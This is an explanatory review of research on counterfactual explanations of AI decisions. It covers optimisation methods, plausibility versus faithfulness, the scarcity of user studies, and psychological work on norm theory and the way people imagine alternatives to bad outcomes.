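# How people judge the credibility of counterfactual explanations of AI decisions

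## What a counterfactual explanation is and what makes one credible

A counterfactual explanation of an AI decision is a statement that the decision would have been different if a named part of the input had been different. The usual example is a refused loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, imagined an applicant who receives a letter telling her that the bank refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. The first statement is a causal explanation, which attributes the decision to a named part of the input. The second is a counterfactual explanation. Its general form is that the model returned score p when certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed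 the same.

Wachter and colleagues wrote during a legal debate over whether the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They thought an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of these aims requires explaining the inner workings of a model with millions of parameters. The idea spread quickly. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 distinct methods for producing counterfactual explanations.

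Each of those methods produces explanations for a reviewer, meaning anyone who reads an explanation and judges it, such as the applicant, a loan officer, or a volunteer in an experiment. An explanation is credible if the reviewer believes it. The standard method for finding counterfactual explanations does not measure credibility.

### The search for a small change

Wachter and colleagues treat the task as an optimisation problem. Given a person's file, find an altered file that gets the wanted output and differs from the original as little as possible:

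$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x_i,x')$$

$x_i$ is the original file, and $x'$ is a candidate for the altered one. The model is $f_w$. Its internal weights $w$, which training adjusts to fit the data, stay fixed while the search changes the input. The wanted output is $y'$. The squared term is a loss that is zero when the altered file gets exactly the wanted output and grows as the output gets further from it. The term $d$ is the distance between the two files. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the importance of the loss relative to the distance. The procedure raises $\lambda$ step by step, solving for $x'$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$.

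Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, write the same trade-off as a loss plus the distance multiplied by a weight $C$. If both versions use the same loss and distance and keep their weights fixed, they pick the same altered file when $C = 1/\lambda$.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by a measure of how much that feature varies between people:

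$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of feature $k$ is the median distance between each person's value and the feature's median in the data. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less when the feature varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to change only one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

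An altered file is valid if the model changes its decision when given that file. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) scores a method's validity as the share of people whose altered file gets the desired decision. The nearest counterfactual is the valid one that changes the input least, according to the distance measure the designer chose.

The choice of distance measure can decide whether a counterfactual makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, where 0 was an average prediction. They then searched for changes that would bring each of five students to 0. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a prediction of −0.57. Under plain squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4. Under the MAD distance,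 the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. The search also changed the race of the two black students in the group to white, which is good evidence that the network's output depended on race but is useless to the students as advice.

The problem is more extreme with images, where changes to pixels that are too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's label, apparently because the altered image falls slightly outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues concluded that whether the altered input comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

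### Three explanations of one refusal

A toy example, invented for the purpose, helps to keep the terms apart. A lender's model computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × amount + 4 if the applicant has a landline

with money in units of 10,000 euros, and the lender approves any application that scores 0 or above. An applicant earns 30,000 euros, asks for 30,000 euros and has no landline. The score is 6 − 9 = −3, so the lender refuses. Here are three explanations the applicant might receive.

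| "We would have approved the loan if..." | New score | Valid? | Easy to believe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you had asked for 20,000 euros" | 6 − 6 = 0 | Yes | Yes |
| "you had had a landline" | 6 − 9 + 4 = 1 | Yes | No |
| "you had earned 40,000 euros" | 8 − 9 = −1 | No | Yes |

The landline is an odd feature, but a model could learn to give it weight from past records if people with landlines happened to repay more often. The income explanation is slightly wrong, because the score would reach 0 at 45,000 euros, not 40,000. An applicant who cannot run the model has no way of knowing which figure is right. Someone who believed the letter, got the raise and applied again for the same loan would be refused again.

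Suppose that income and loan amount both have a MAD of 10,000 euros. Asking for 10,000 euros less is then a change of size 1, and earning 15,000 euros more is a change of size 1.5, so the search prefers the smaller loan to the higher income. The designer has to decide how large a change it is to go from "no" to "yes" on having a landline. If that change counts as 0.5, the search returns the landline explanation, which is the only one in the table that is true but that hardly anyone would believe.

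### Could it have happened, and would it have mattered?

To find a counterfactual explanation credible, a reviewer has to accept that the change could have happened and that it would have altered the decision. Anyone can order a landline, so the landline explanation fails only because a reviewer would doubt that having one would change the decision. With an income of 300,000 euros, the same applicant would score 51 and nobody would doubt the approval, but an explanation based on that income isn't credible because nobody can picture this applicant earning that much.

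Judging the "if" part of a counterfactual takes knowledge of people and the world. An alternative is plausible if it seems realistic and sensible to a person. Psychologists have defined this in several ways, and Kuhl and colleagues list ease of imagining, closeness to what actually happened, likelihood, and fit with what the person already knows. These criteria overlap but don't always agree. For example, a lottery win is easy to imagine but very unlikely. Norm theory, a psychological account of which alternatives come to mind after an event, is also relevant to judging plausibility.

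The general form of the explanation also creates a difficulty because it holds every other variable constant. A higher income usually comes with a different job, more hours or more years of experience. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model of such links because they considered an accurate one hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay reader. They did suggest calculating changes in income and career together to make the result realistic. Otherwise, a reviewer may reject an "if" part even when its numbers are ordinary, because the change would not have happened on its own.

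The "then" part is a claim about the model, which the reviewer usually cannot see. But the reviewer has a view of how lending works or ought to work. Lenders care about income, so the false income explanation sounds right, but they have no obvious reason to care about landlines. This is an inference from the structure of the task, and only experiments can show how far real reviewers reason this way.

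### Typical of the data

Computer scientists often use "plausible" for a property they can calculate without asking people for their judgments. In *Fair Recourse for All*, a counterfactual is plausible if its feature values lie within the distribution of the data. One way to estimate this is with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted examples and tends to do badly on inputs unlike its training data. Markou (2026), in *FCx*, measures what she calls realism with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. "Data-typical" is a better name for the property, because it means that the altered input lies close to real examples. Some algorithms enforce it as a hard constraint on the search.

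A check of this kind should catch the grade average of 8.4 and Keane and colleagues' example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is numerically very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense. However, it covers only part of what a reviewer judges. In the toy example, a file with income 3, amount 3 and a landline might look just like hundreds of files the lender already holds. The altered file would be data-typical, but the explanation would still be hard to believe because of its "then" part, the decision it says would follow.

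Checking whether a counterfactual is typical of the data can also miss problems in its "if" part. Markou gives the example of altering a person's race to secure a job offer. An otherwise identical applicant of another race may be entirely typical of the data, but the actual applicant could not make that change. Markou therefore treats feasibility as a separate requirement.

In their survey, Keane and colleagues object to inferring that an explanation is plausible because it falls within the data distribution. Papers commonly supported claims of plausibility by measuring a property the method had built in, for instance that a generative model produced examples within the distribution. Keane and colleagues argue that inputs outside the data may well be implausible, though even that needs checking with people, and that inputs inside the data only *may* be plausible.

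### What convinces a reader and what is true of the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished between plausibility and faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which is broader than seeming realistic and comes close to what credibility means here. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either one without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component trained on human-written justifications to write one for each decision. Its justifications will tend to sound acceptable to people, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model reached the decision.

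They think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In a second 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

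Jacovi and Goldberg make two arguments that bear directly on experiments with reviewers. The first is that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Reviewers' ratings therefore measure only how convincing an explanation is. The second is that an explanation can help people do better at a task without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

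Counterfactual explanations are easier to check than most, because anyone with access to the model can test part of the claim by feeding in the altered file. One condition Jacovi and Goldberg draw from the literature is that an explanation is unfaithful if it implies decisions the model does not make. "Income 40,000" fails this condition. The lender can run the test, but it is not available to the applicant at home.

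Passing the test is only the minimum for a credible counterfactual. A second lender's model might ignore income and landlines and approve every request for 20,000 euros or less. "If you had asked for 20,000 euros" would then be valid for both lenders, even though they reach their decisions in quite different ways. Similarly, Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. For reasons like these, Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will misdescribe it somewhere.

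This distinction was made for earlier systems, but recent work also applies it to language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, separates faithful explanations from fluent and persuasive ones, and describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find that a recent technique for turning a model's internal states into readable English can produce explanations that are fluent but not faithful, because its test of success does not check whether the English is true.

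### How often researchers have asked people

Researchers rarely test counterfactual explanations with users, according to the survey by Keane and colleagues. Of the 117 papers on counterfactual explanations in the survey, 36 (31%) reported any user study. Only 25 (21%) tested the specific method the paper proposed, which seems to be the source of the "21%" in the survey's abstract. Only 7 of the 100 papers that introduced a method compared it with another method in a user study.

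Most of the user studies found counterfactual explanations helpful, but many compared them with no explanation, and that comparison cannot show which ones people believe. Many also had few participants or poor statistics. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), from an overlapping group of researchers, made the same two criticisms a year later.

The counts are now five years old, but *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still cites the 21% and the 7% as the state of the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a newer count for explainable AI as a whole. It started from 18,254 papers, found 253 that mentioned some kind of human evaluation in their titles or abstracts, and confirmed that 128 of them, or 0.7% of the total, included a study with people. That figure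 is probably too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "test" and "feedback", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only a "user study". The 0.7% can't be compared with the 31% to show a decline.

The shortage matters more because a method's good score on the calculated measures is poor evidence that the people who receive its explanations will think well of them. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had participants rate counterfactual explanations from three datasets on several aspects of quality, then compared the ratings with a comprehensive set of standard metrics. The correlations were generally weak and differed strongly from one dataset to the next.

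## How people imagine a bad outcome undone

When something goes badly, people often imagine how it could have gone differently, and they tend to imagine similar changes. Someone who fails an exam might think "if only I hadn't spent so much time with my friends". Psychologists call this counterfactual thinking. They have mostly studied it by giving participants short stories about accidents, robberies and missed flights, then asking what they would change in the story or how upset the people in it would be.

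In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people answer many questions about events by running something like a simulation in their heads. A person sets the starting conditions, lets the story run and notices how easily it reaches a given outcome. If it gets there easily, the person judges that the outcome could easily have happened in reality.

In one of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, two men share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Asked who would be more upset, 96% of a sample of students said Mr Tees. Both men had expected to miss their flights and both did, so Mr Tees has lost no more than Mr Crane. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that he would be more upset because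 it is easier to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than thirty. They find this odd, since Mr Crane can presumably imagine even a unicorn and so ought to be able to imagine arriving half an hour earlier. Something must limit which alternatives people can easily imagine, and they set out to find the rules.

### Mr Jones's drive home

Their main study used a story about a fatal accident. Mr Jones, a 47-year-old bank executive with three children and a sick wife, is driving home from work. At a major intersection the light turns amber and he brakes hard, as his family knows he often does, although he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he starts to cross, and a truck driven at top speed by a teenage boy on drugs hits and kills him. In the days that follow, his family often thinks "if only...", and participants had to complete this thought in writing.

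The story came in two versions. In the route version, which 62 students read, Mr Jones left work at his regular time but drove along the shore to enjoy the view instead of taking his regular route. In the time version, which 61 students read, he took his regular route but left early to do some chores at home. Kahneman and Tversky counted what each student changed in their first completion.

| The first "if only" changed... | Route version (unusual route) | Time version (unusual time) |
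|---|---|---|
| the route | 33 | 8 |
| the time he left | 2 | 16 |
| what he did at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| the boy's part in it | 13 | 18 |
| something else | 3 | 1 |

The columns add up to 65 and 62, slightly more than the number of students in each group, and Kahneman and Tversky don't explain why. Still, of the 59 completions that changed the route or the time, 49 (83%) changed whichever was unusual that day back to normal.

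That percentage leaves out the other 68 completions, more than half of the total. About a quarter of all completions changed what Mr Jones did at the amber light, where he acted as he usually did. The tendency to restore what was normal was also much stronger for the route (33 of 35) than for the time (16 of 24). So people tended to change unusual events, but many changed something else.

Kahneman and Tversky sorted the possible changes into three kinds, named after terms from cross-country skiing. A downhill change removes something surprising from the story, an uphill change adds something unlikely, and a horizontal change replaces one arbitrary value with another that is just as likely. People often made downhill changes, rarely made uphill ones and never made horizontal ones. Nobody wrote, for example, that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds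 earlier, although that was true and would have taken the smallest change. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that the mental distance from an exception to the norm is shorter than from the norm to the same exception, just as skiing from a peak to the valley takes less effort than skiing back up.

They were also surprised that so few people removed the boy, the obvious cause of the crash. They suspected that people change whatever they are paying attention to, and the instructions had directed attention to Mr Jones's family. To test this, they wrote a new ending in which the boy, now named Tom, grabs the car keys from the living room table after a quarrel at home. Some students completed the thought as Mr Jones's relatives would, and others as Tom's would. Among those answering for Tom's relatives, 68% removed Tom from the scene, most often by imagining that the keys had not been left on the table.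 Only 28% of those answering for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

### Norm theory

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, built these findings into a general account of why some events seem normal and others don't. They thought that people often work out what was normal only after an event, by comparing it with alternatives that it brings to mind, rather than by checking it against expectations they already had. In their example, a diner sees a guest at the next table taste the soup and wince. If another guest then stifles a cry over soup from the same tureen, the diner is not surprised, even if he had not predicted it, because the second incident reminds him of the first and seems normal beside it.

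An event first brings other events to mind. Some are memories of similar occasions, and others are alternatives the person makes up on the spot. They come to mind with varying strength, and the person may not be aware of them. They all share the features of the original event that the person treats as fixed, and vary in its mutable features, which are those the person can easily imagine being different. Someone thinking about Mr Jones's death will imagine him taking other routes but probably not having another profession.

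For each feature, the strengths add up. Kahneman and Miller describe the calculation in words and a diagram, and it can be written like this:

$$A(v)=\sum_i a_i(v)\qquad\qquad N(v)=\frac{A(v)}{\max_u A(u)}$$

Here $v$ is a possible value of the feature, such as one of the routes home, and $a_i(v)$ is how strongly event $i$ brings that value to mind. The total $A(v)$ is the value's availability. The value's normality $N(v)$ is its availability divided by that of the most available value, which therefore has a normality of 1.

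Suppose, with invented numbers, that when someone thinks about Mr Jones's drive, his regular route has an availability of 10 and the shore road has an availability of 2. Their normalities are then 1 and 0.2. If remembering several other drives along the shore raises the shore road's availability to 5, its normality rises to 0.5, while the regular route's stays at 1. Probabilities can't behave like this because they must add up to one, so raising one route's probability would lower the other's. Surprise can also break the rules of probability. Hearing that the favourite lost the first set of a tennis match may be more surprising than hearing that she lost the first set and won the match, although the second report can't be more probable than the first.

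The theory explains the lopsided results of the accident study. The regular route comes to mind most easily, so a drive along the shore makes people think of it, while a drive along the regular route mostly makes them think of other drives along the same route. When people try to imagine an accident undone, they therefore think of replacing an exceptional event with a normal one much more readily than the reverse.

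How mutable a feature is can also depend on whether people see it as a cause or an effect. In one small experiment, Kahneman and Miller gave participants the body weights of ten weightlifters and the most each had lifted. The tenth lifter broke the trend. On some sheets he was 3 kg heavier than the ninth but lifted 30 kg more, and on the others he was 30 kg heavier but lifted only 3 kg more. Most participants found this surprising and corrected one of the two numbers. Of those who did, 86% changed the weight he lifted, which is the effect, rather than his body weight, which is the cause.

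### Control, action and order

People also prefer to change something the person could have controlled. *Imaginative Thought*, Byrne's (2026) review of her own and others' research, describes an experiment in which a woman can win some chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head within 30 seconds. She chooses between two sealed envelopes, one containing an easy sum, such as 7 × 3, and the other a hard one, such as 67 × 83. She gets the hard sum and fails. When participants imagined how she might think things could have turned out differently, they tended to write "if only she had chosen the other envelope", rather than giving her more time or a pen and paper, which she had no control over.

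This result complements the accident study because she had no habit of picking envelope B, so picking A was not exceptional. Her choice was easy to imagine undone because it was hers and the other envelope was on the table. But she chose blindly, so the choice people focus on need not be one she could have made better at the time.

People seem to find it easier to imagine undoing an action than a failure to act. In the standard demonstration, reported by Kahneman and Miller, Mr Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it. Mr George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both learn that they would have been $1,200 better off with shares in B. Of 138 participants, 92% said that Mr George would feel more regret. The researchers infer that he can more easily imagine having kept his shares than Mr Paul can imagine having switched, but the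 participants judged regret, not ease of imagining. The effect also depends on what people regard as normal. Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020), in *Impact of past behavior normality*, cite later experiments in which changing what was normal reversed the result, so that people expected more regret over doing nothing.

The order of events also affects which one people undo. Kahneman and Miller asked people to quickly replace one of the letters in XF with another consonant, and a clear majority replaced the F. Kahneman and Miller suggested that the later of two events is generally easier to change. But according to Byrne's summary of later research, people tend to undo the most recent event when the events are unconnected, as when two people draw cards one after the other, and the first event when each causes the next. If a burst pipe floods a road, and the flood forces a driver into a detour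 that makes her late, people would be expected to undo the burst pipe.

Researchers still disagree about some of these order effects. *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios* comments on experiments that Thanawala and Erb published in 2024. In double prevention, one event stops a second event from preventing an outcome, as when a player blocks a goalkeeper who would have saved the shot. According to the commentary, participants seem to prefer imagining alternatives to recent events, and a model of causal judgement based on this preference reproduces the pattern of results. This evidence is indirect because it comes from how well the model fits people's causal judgements, not from a record of what they imagined.

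### "It wouldn't have happened if" and "it happened because"

People often give one answer when asked for a cause and another when asked for an "if only". The two answers should match if people reasoned according to a long tradition in philosophy, which analyses "A caused B" as "if A hadn't happened, B wouldn't have happened". Byrne describes a story, close to that of Mr Jones, in which a drunk driver swerves into a man driving home on a route he didn't usually take. Participants tended to say that the accident wouldn't have happened if the man had taken his regular route, but that the drunk driver caused it.

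The two tasks may not be comparable, because an "if only" can be a lament rather than an explanation. To address this, Deighan and Byrne, in a study that Byrne summarises, reused the sealed-envelope story and asked for an explanation in both cases. Participants completed a sentence for the woman, who was trying to give the best explanation she could of what happened. When it began "it wouldn't have happened if...", they still tended to finish it with her choice of envelope. When it began "it happened because...", they wrote that she had only 30 seconds, wasn't allowed a pen and paper, couldn't concentrate, was bad at mathematics, or had bad luck. In the "because" condition, they named things outside her control as often as things within it. Byrne's review gives no percentages for either condition.

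In *Spontaneous counterfactual thoughts and causal explanations*, McEleney and Byrne (2006) found a related difference without giving participants the start of a sentence. Participants produced counterfactual thoughts more often about controllable than uncontrollable events, and causal explanations more often about unexpected than expected events. This doesn't fit easily with a simple reading of norm theory, which suggests that unexpectedness should influence counterfactual thoughts.

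Byrne proposes that people consider the same possibilities in both cases but choose from them differently. They complete "it happened because" with a strong cause, one that regularly goes together with the outcome, but they complete "it wouldn't have happened if" with whatever is easiest to change, which is often only a background condition. The man's choice of route didn't make the drunk driver swerve, but imagining him on his regular route is a simple way to save him.

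Some philosophers and psychologists take the same results as evidence that people have two separate ideas of causation, one concerned with what made a difference to the outcome and the other with the force or mechanism that brought it about. Byrne counters with experiments in which the available alternatives also affect causal judgements. In one, a runner takes a legal painkiller for a minor ankle injury, suffers fatigue as a side effect and loses her race by milliseconds. Participants gave the painkiller a bigger causal role if she could have taken another one without side effects, and a smaller role if the other one would have had the same effects. So people sometimes consider alternatives when they judge causes, though this doesn't show that they do so whenever they say "because".

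### How strong is the pull of the normal?

People react more strongly to a bad outcome when it follows unusual behaviour, which psychologists call the exceptionality effect. Kahneman and Miller demonstrated it with two short stories. In one, Mr Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a man a ride and gets robbed, and 88% of 138 participants expected Mr Jones to feel more regret. In the other, Mr Adams has an accident on his regular route home, and Mr White has a similar one on a route he takes only for a change of scenery. Of 92 participants, 82% thought Mr White would be more upset.

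Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated both experiments with 342 American participants recruited online. They got 92% for the hitchhiker story and 81% for the accident, almost the same as the original results. They also asked which habit was more common in society, and 95% of participants chose Mr Jones's habit of not picking people up. Since Mr Smith was the one whose habit was unusual, Mr Jones's behaviour was exceptional because it departed from his own habit.

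Kutscher and Feldman had less success replicating an experiment by Miller and McFarland (1986). In that story, a man called Mr Paul walks in on a robbery at a shop, gets shot and loses the use of his right arm. The original participants awarded him 0.36 standard deviations more compensation if he was in a shop he rarely visited than if he was in his usual one. Kutscher and Feldman ran the experiment twice, with 342 participants each time and a story they had to reconstruct from the published description. They found differences of 0.09 and 0.05, neither of which was statistically significant. But when they asked how much Mr Paul would regret what happened, they found clear differences of 0.50 and 0.56.

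The regret ratings also suggest that an exception to routine increases regret even when the person has no control over it, and perhaps more when they choose it. Some participants read that Mr Paul went to the other shop because he wanted a change, and others that he went because his usual shop had closed for renovations. In the second attempt, average regret on a five-point scale was 3.96 for the usual shop, 4.34 for the forced exception and 4.69 for the chosen one. The order was the same in the first attempt, but the gap between the two exceptions was smaller and could have been due to chance.

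The two kinds of experiment also differ in design. Everyone who read about the hitchhikers compared two men who differed in only one way, and had to pick one. Each participant in the robbery experiment read about only one visit to one shop. Kutscher and Feldman think the side-by-side comparison may exaggerate the effect, since people rarely see two identical misfortunes next to each other in everyday life.

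Fillon and colleagues analysed the two designs separately in their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. They report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Thirteen side-by-side studies gave a converted g of 1.98. The 35 experiments in which each participant saw only one kind of behaviour gave a g of 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.79). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person in the exception group would score higher than one in the routine group about 92% of the time with a g of 1.98, and about 66% of the time with a g of 0.60.

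Most of these studies measured regret or other bad feelings, for which g was 0.66. For counterfactual thoughts themselves, g was 0.39, which corresponds to about 61%. The effect is real, but much of what people imagine may depend on other influences.

According to the matching account, a rival to norm theory, people undo an unusual outcome by changing something unusual and an ordinary outcome by changing something ordinary. Gavanski and Wells (1989), whose study Fillon and colleagues describe, told participants about a good or bad student who got a low grade after exceptional or routine events. To undo the good student's low grade, which was unusual, participants mainly changed exceptional behaviour to normal behaviour. Norm theory also predicts this, so the bad student is a better test between the two accounts. A low grade is ordinary for him, so the matching account predicts that people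 will undo it by changing part of his routine.

If that is right, the stories about shootings and fatal crashes have made the exceptionality effect look more general than it is. Fillon and colleagues expected the effect to be stronger for rare outcomes and tested this, along with four other conditions that might change its size. The conditions they single out as making a difference are whether the routine was also the status quo and whether it involved acting or doing nothing, not how rare the outcome was.

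Kahneman and Miller's account of norm theory includes an exception to the rule, from an unpublished study by Read. Participants looked at the hands of two card players and changed one card to reverse the result. Strong hands are rarer than weak ones, so a preference for the normal should have led people to weaken the winning hand, but a significant majority strengthened the losing one. People seem to like imagining improvements, and in this study that preference outweighed the preference for the normal.

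### Judging an alternative that someone else supplies

Almost all of these experiments asked people to come up with an alternative or to say how someone would feel. Believing an alternative that somebody else has supplied is a different task, because people can easily accept one they would have struggled to think of. For example, hardly any reader would think on their own of Mr Jones arriving three seconds earlier, but anyone who heard the suggestion would probably agree that he could have done so and would have lived.

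There is some reason to expect the two to go together. Under the simulation heuristic, people judge an outcome to be likely when they can easily imagine a path to it. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people find a story plausible if events mostly take their expected course, and improbable if it needs rare events and strange coincidences. They also suspected that plausibility depends more on the least plausible step in a story than on the number of steps. But they based this on informal observation and said that research was lacking.

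Philosophers such as David Lewis had compared possible worlds by how close they are to the actual one. Kahneman and Miller proposed that a possibility seems close when people can reach it by changing mutable features. A world in which a passenger arrives five minutes earlier is closer than one in which she arrives half an hour earlier. The missed-flight experiment measured only how upset people thought each traveller would be. People may well find the closer world more believable too, but the experiment didn't test this.

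There is also evidence that people can find something easier to imagine without judging it more likely. Kutscher and Feldman asked people how far each of the two car accidents was a random coincidence. The ratings were nearly the same for the usual and the unusual route, although 81% of participants expected more regret after the unusual one. In Miller and McFarland's experiment, people judged a shooting to be very unlikely in either shop, with no measurable difference between the two. The exception changed how people reacted to the outcome but not how likely they thought it was.

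When people are given a counterfactual, they also don't have to think of an alternative themselves. Byrne describes an eye-tracking experiment in which participants looked at several pictures while hearing that if there had been roses in the shop, there would have been lilies. Within a few hundred milliseconds of hearing the second half, they tended to look at a crossed-out picture of roses and lilies, then back and forth between it and the same picture without the cross. They evidently had both the imagined shop and the real one in mind. People who heard the plain statement "if there are roses then there are lilies" looked mostly at the picture without the cross.

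Byrne's work on impossible events suggests that people can accept the link between the two parts of a counterfactual without believing that the first part could ever have happened. For example, people consider that "if people were made of steel, they would not bruise easily" could be true and that "if people were made of steel, they would bruise easily" could be false, even though nobody could be made of steel. They take the impossible "if" part as given and use what they know about steel to judge what would follow.

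## Unexpected AI decisions and unusual inputs

When people imagine how a bad outcome could have been avoided, they often start by changing something unusual back to normal. If they judge counterfactual explanations of AI decisions the same way, the explanation they favour will depend on what is usual for the person the decision is about, even if the model has no record of what is usual for that person.

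In the earlier example of an invented lender, the model refuses a man who earns 30,000 euros and asks for 30,000 euros. Two valid explanations are "if you had asked for 20,000 euros" and "if you had earned 45,000 euros", and either change would bring his score to exactly 0. The man could have either of two histories.

| | Usually asks for | Usually earns | Exceptional this time | Explanation he should favour |
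|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 20,000 | 30,000 | the amount | "asked for 20,000" |
| Second history | 30,000 | 45,000 | the income | "earned 45,000" |

The model uses only the current figures, so the score, the refusal and the two valid explanations are the same in both histories. But the refusal brings different alternatives to the applicant's mind. In the first history, he remembers applications for 20,000 euros, so the smaller amount occurs to him at once. He earned 30,000 euros each time, so nothing he remembers suggests an income of 45,000. In the second history, he remembers the higher income but no applications for smaller loans.

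A standard search for the nearest counterfactual ignores all this. With the distances used earlier, it returns the smaller loan both times, so in the second history the lender would send him the explanation he finds harder to picture.

The prediction is weaker than the table suggests, because people also tend to undo things that were under the person's control. The applicant chose how much to ask for, but he may not have chosen to earn less. The tendencies to undo unusual things and controllable things both favour the explanation that changes the amount in the first history, but they conflict in the second. The prediction is therefore only that people will favour that explanation less in the second history than in the first, whichever explanation they prefer overall.

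Whether an input seems unusual also depends on who is reading the explanation. The applicant knows his own past, but a loan officer with only the current file would have to compare him with other applicants. If most people with his income ask for 30,000 euros, the officer will see nothing odd about a request for that amount, even if it is unusual for this applicant.

An unusual input may make only the "if" part of a counterfactual explanation easier to imagine. Suppose a loan applicant had a landline for twenty years and cancelled it last month. When told "if you had had a landline, we would have approved the loan", he can easily imagine still having one, but he has no more reason than before to think that a lender cares about landlines.

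### When the decision is a surprise

In both histories, the man's usual application would have scored 0 and been approved, so the refusal probably surprises him. An unexpected decision differs from an unusual input, and researchers have studied unexpected decisions more directly.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites research suggesting that users ask for explanations when they notice an anomaly, and that they ask for contrastive explanations more often when a program's behaviour seems inappropriate to them. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened instead of another, which is called the foil. For an applicant surprised by a rejection, the obvious foil is the approval he expected.

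In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, Riveiro and Thill (2021) tested whether explanations should follow expectations in this way. They showed 181 participants outputs from a text classifier, which sorts texts into categories, and gave an explanation for each output. Factual explanations gave the reason the system chose a category, much like the causal explanations in the loan letter. Counterfactual explanations gave the reason it chose that category instead of another. Riveiro and Thill predicted that factual explanations would suit outputs people expected and counterfactual explanations would suit unexpected ones.

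The results supported only the first half of this. Factual explanations were appropriate when the output matched expectations, but neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed appropriate when it didn't. Riveiro and Thill found some signs that their counterfactual explanations contained part of what people needed, and they called the overall result somewhat surprising given what social scientists know about how people explain things to each other.

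There are two reasons not to generalize this result to all counterfactual explanations. First, under the definition used, an explanation of why the system chose one category instead of another need not name a change to the text that would have switched the category, whereas a counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal names a change that would have reversed the decision. Second, the surprising decisions were also wrong. In a talk about the work, *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, Riveiro (2024) states the two hypotheses in terms of correct and incorrect predictions. Someone who sees a program put a text in the wrong category may want to know what went wrong, and a good explanation of a surprising but correct decision might be better received.

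Riveiro and Thill then asked participants in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022) to read about various situations involving a text classifier and say what explanation they would prefer in each. One group picked from a list, and another group, of 55 people according to Riveiro's slides, answered in their own words.

| | Output as expected | Output not as expected |
|---|---|---|
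| Chose from a list | Most wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one | Less agreement |
| Answered in their own words | The same | A slight preference for a mechanistic explanation |

A mechanistic explanation describes how the system's inner workings produced the output. The list Riveiro shows offered a factual explanation, a counterfactual one, a hybrid, other information, or none. Anyone who wanted a mechanistic explanation would have had to choose "other information" or settle for another option. This could account for part of the difference between the two groups. Riveiro and Thill conclude that preferences are sensitive to an experiment's exact set-up, and that this may explain some of the disagreement in the literature.

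The free-text answers make sense if a surprise makes people doubt their whole understanding of the system. A counterfactual explanation describes one change to one case, and a person who no longer knows which factors the program uses may want a more basic explanation. In notes she labels as brainstorming, Riveiro suggests that people might want to know how a system works while they are learning about it, and find counterfactuals useful once they know the basics. Judging by their abstracts, neither experiment followed people long enough to test this.

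Maruf and colleagues got a result closer to the original hypothesis. They wrote explanations that addressed conflicts between a prediction and what a user might expect. Across two user studies, people generally preferred explanations with a contrastive element, and in the first study they found these especially valuable when the prediction differed from their expectations. The two research teams used different systems and explanations, so it is hard to say why only one found an advantage. The claim that surprised people want counterfactual explanations does seem too simple.

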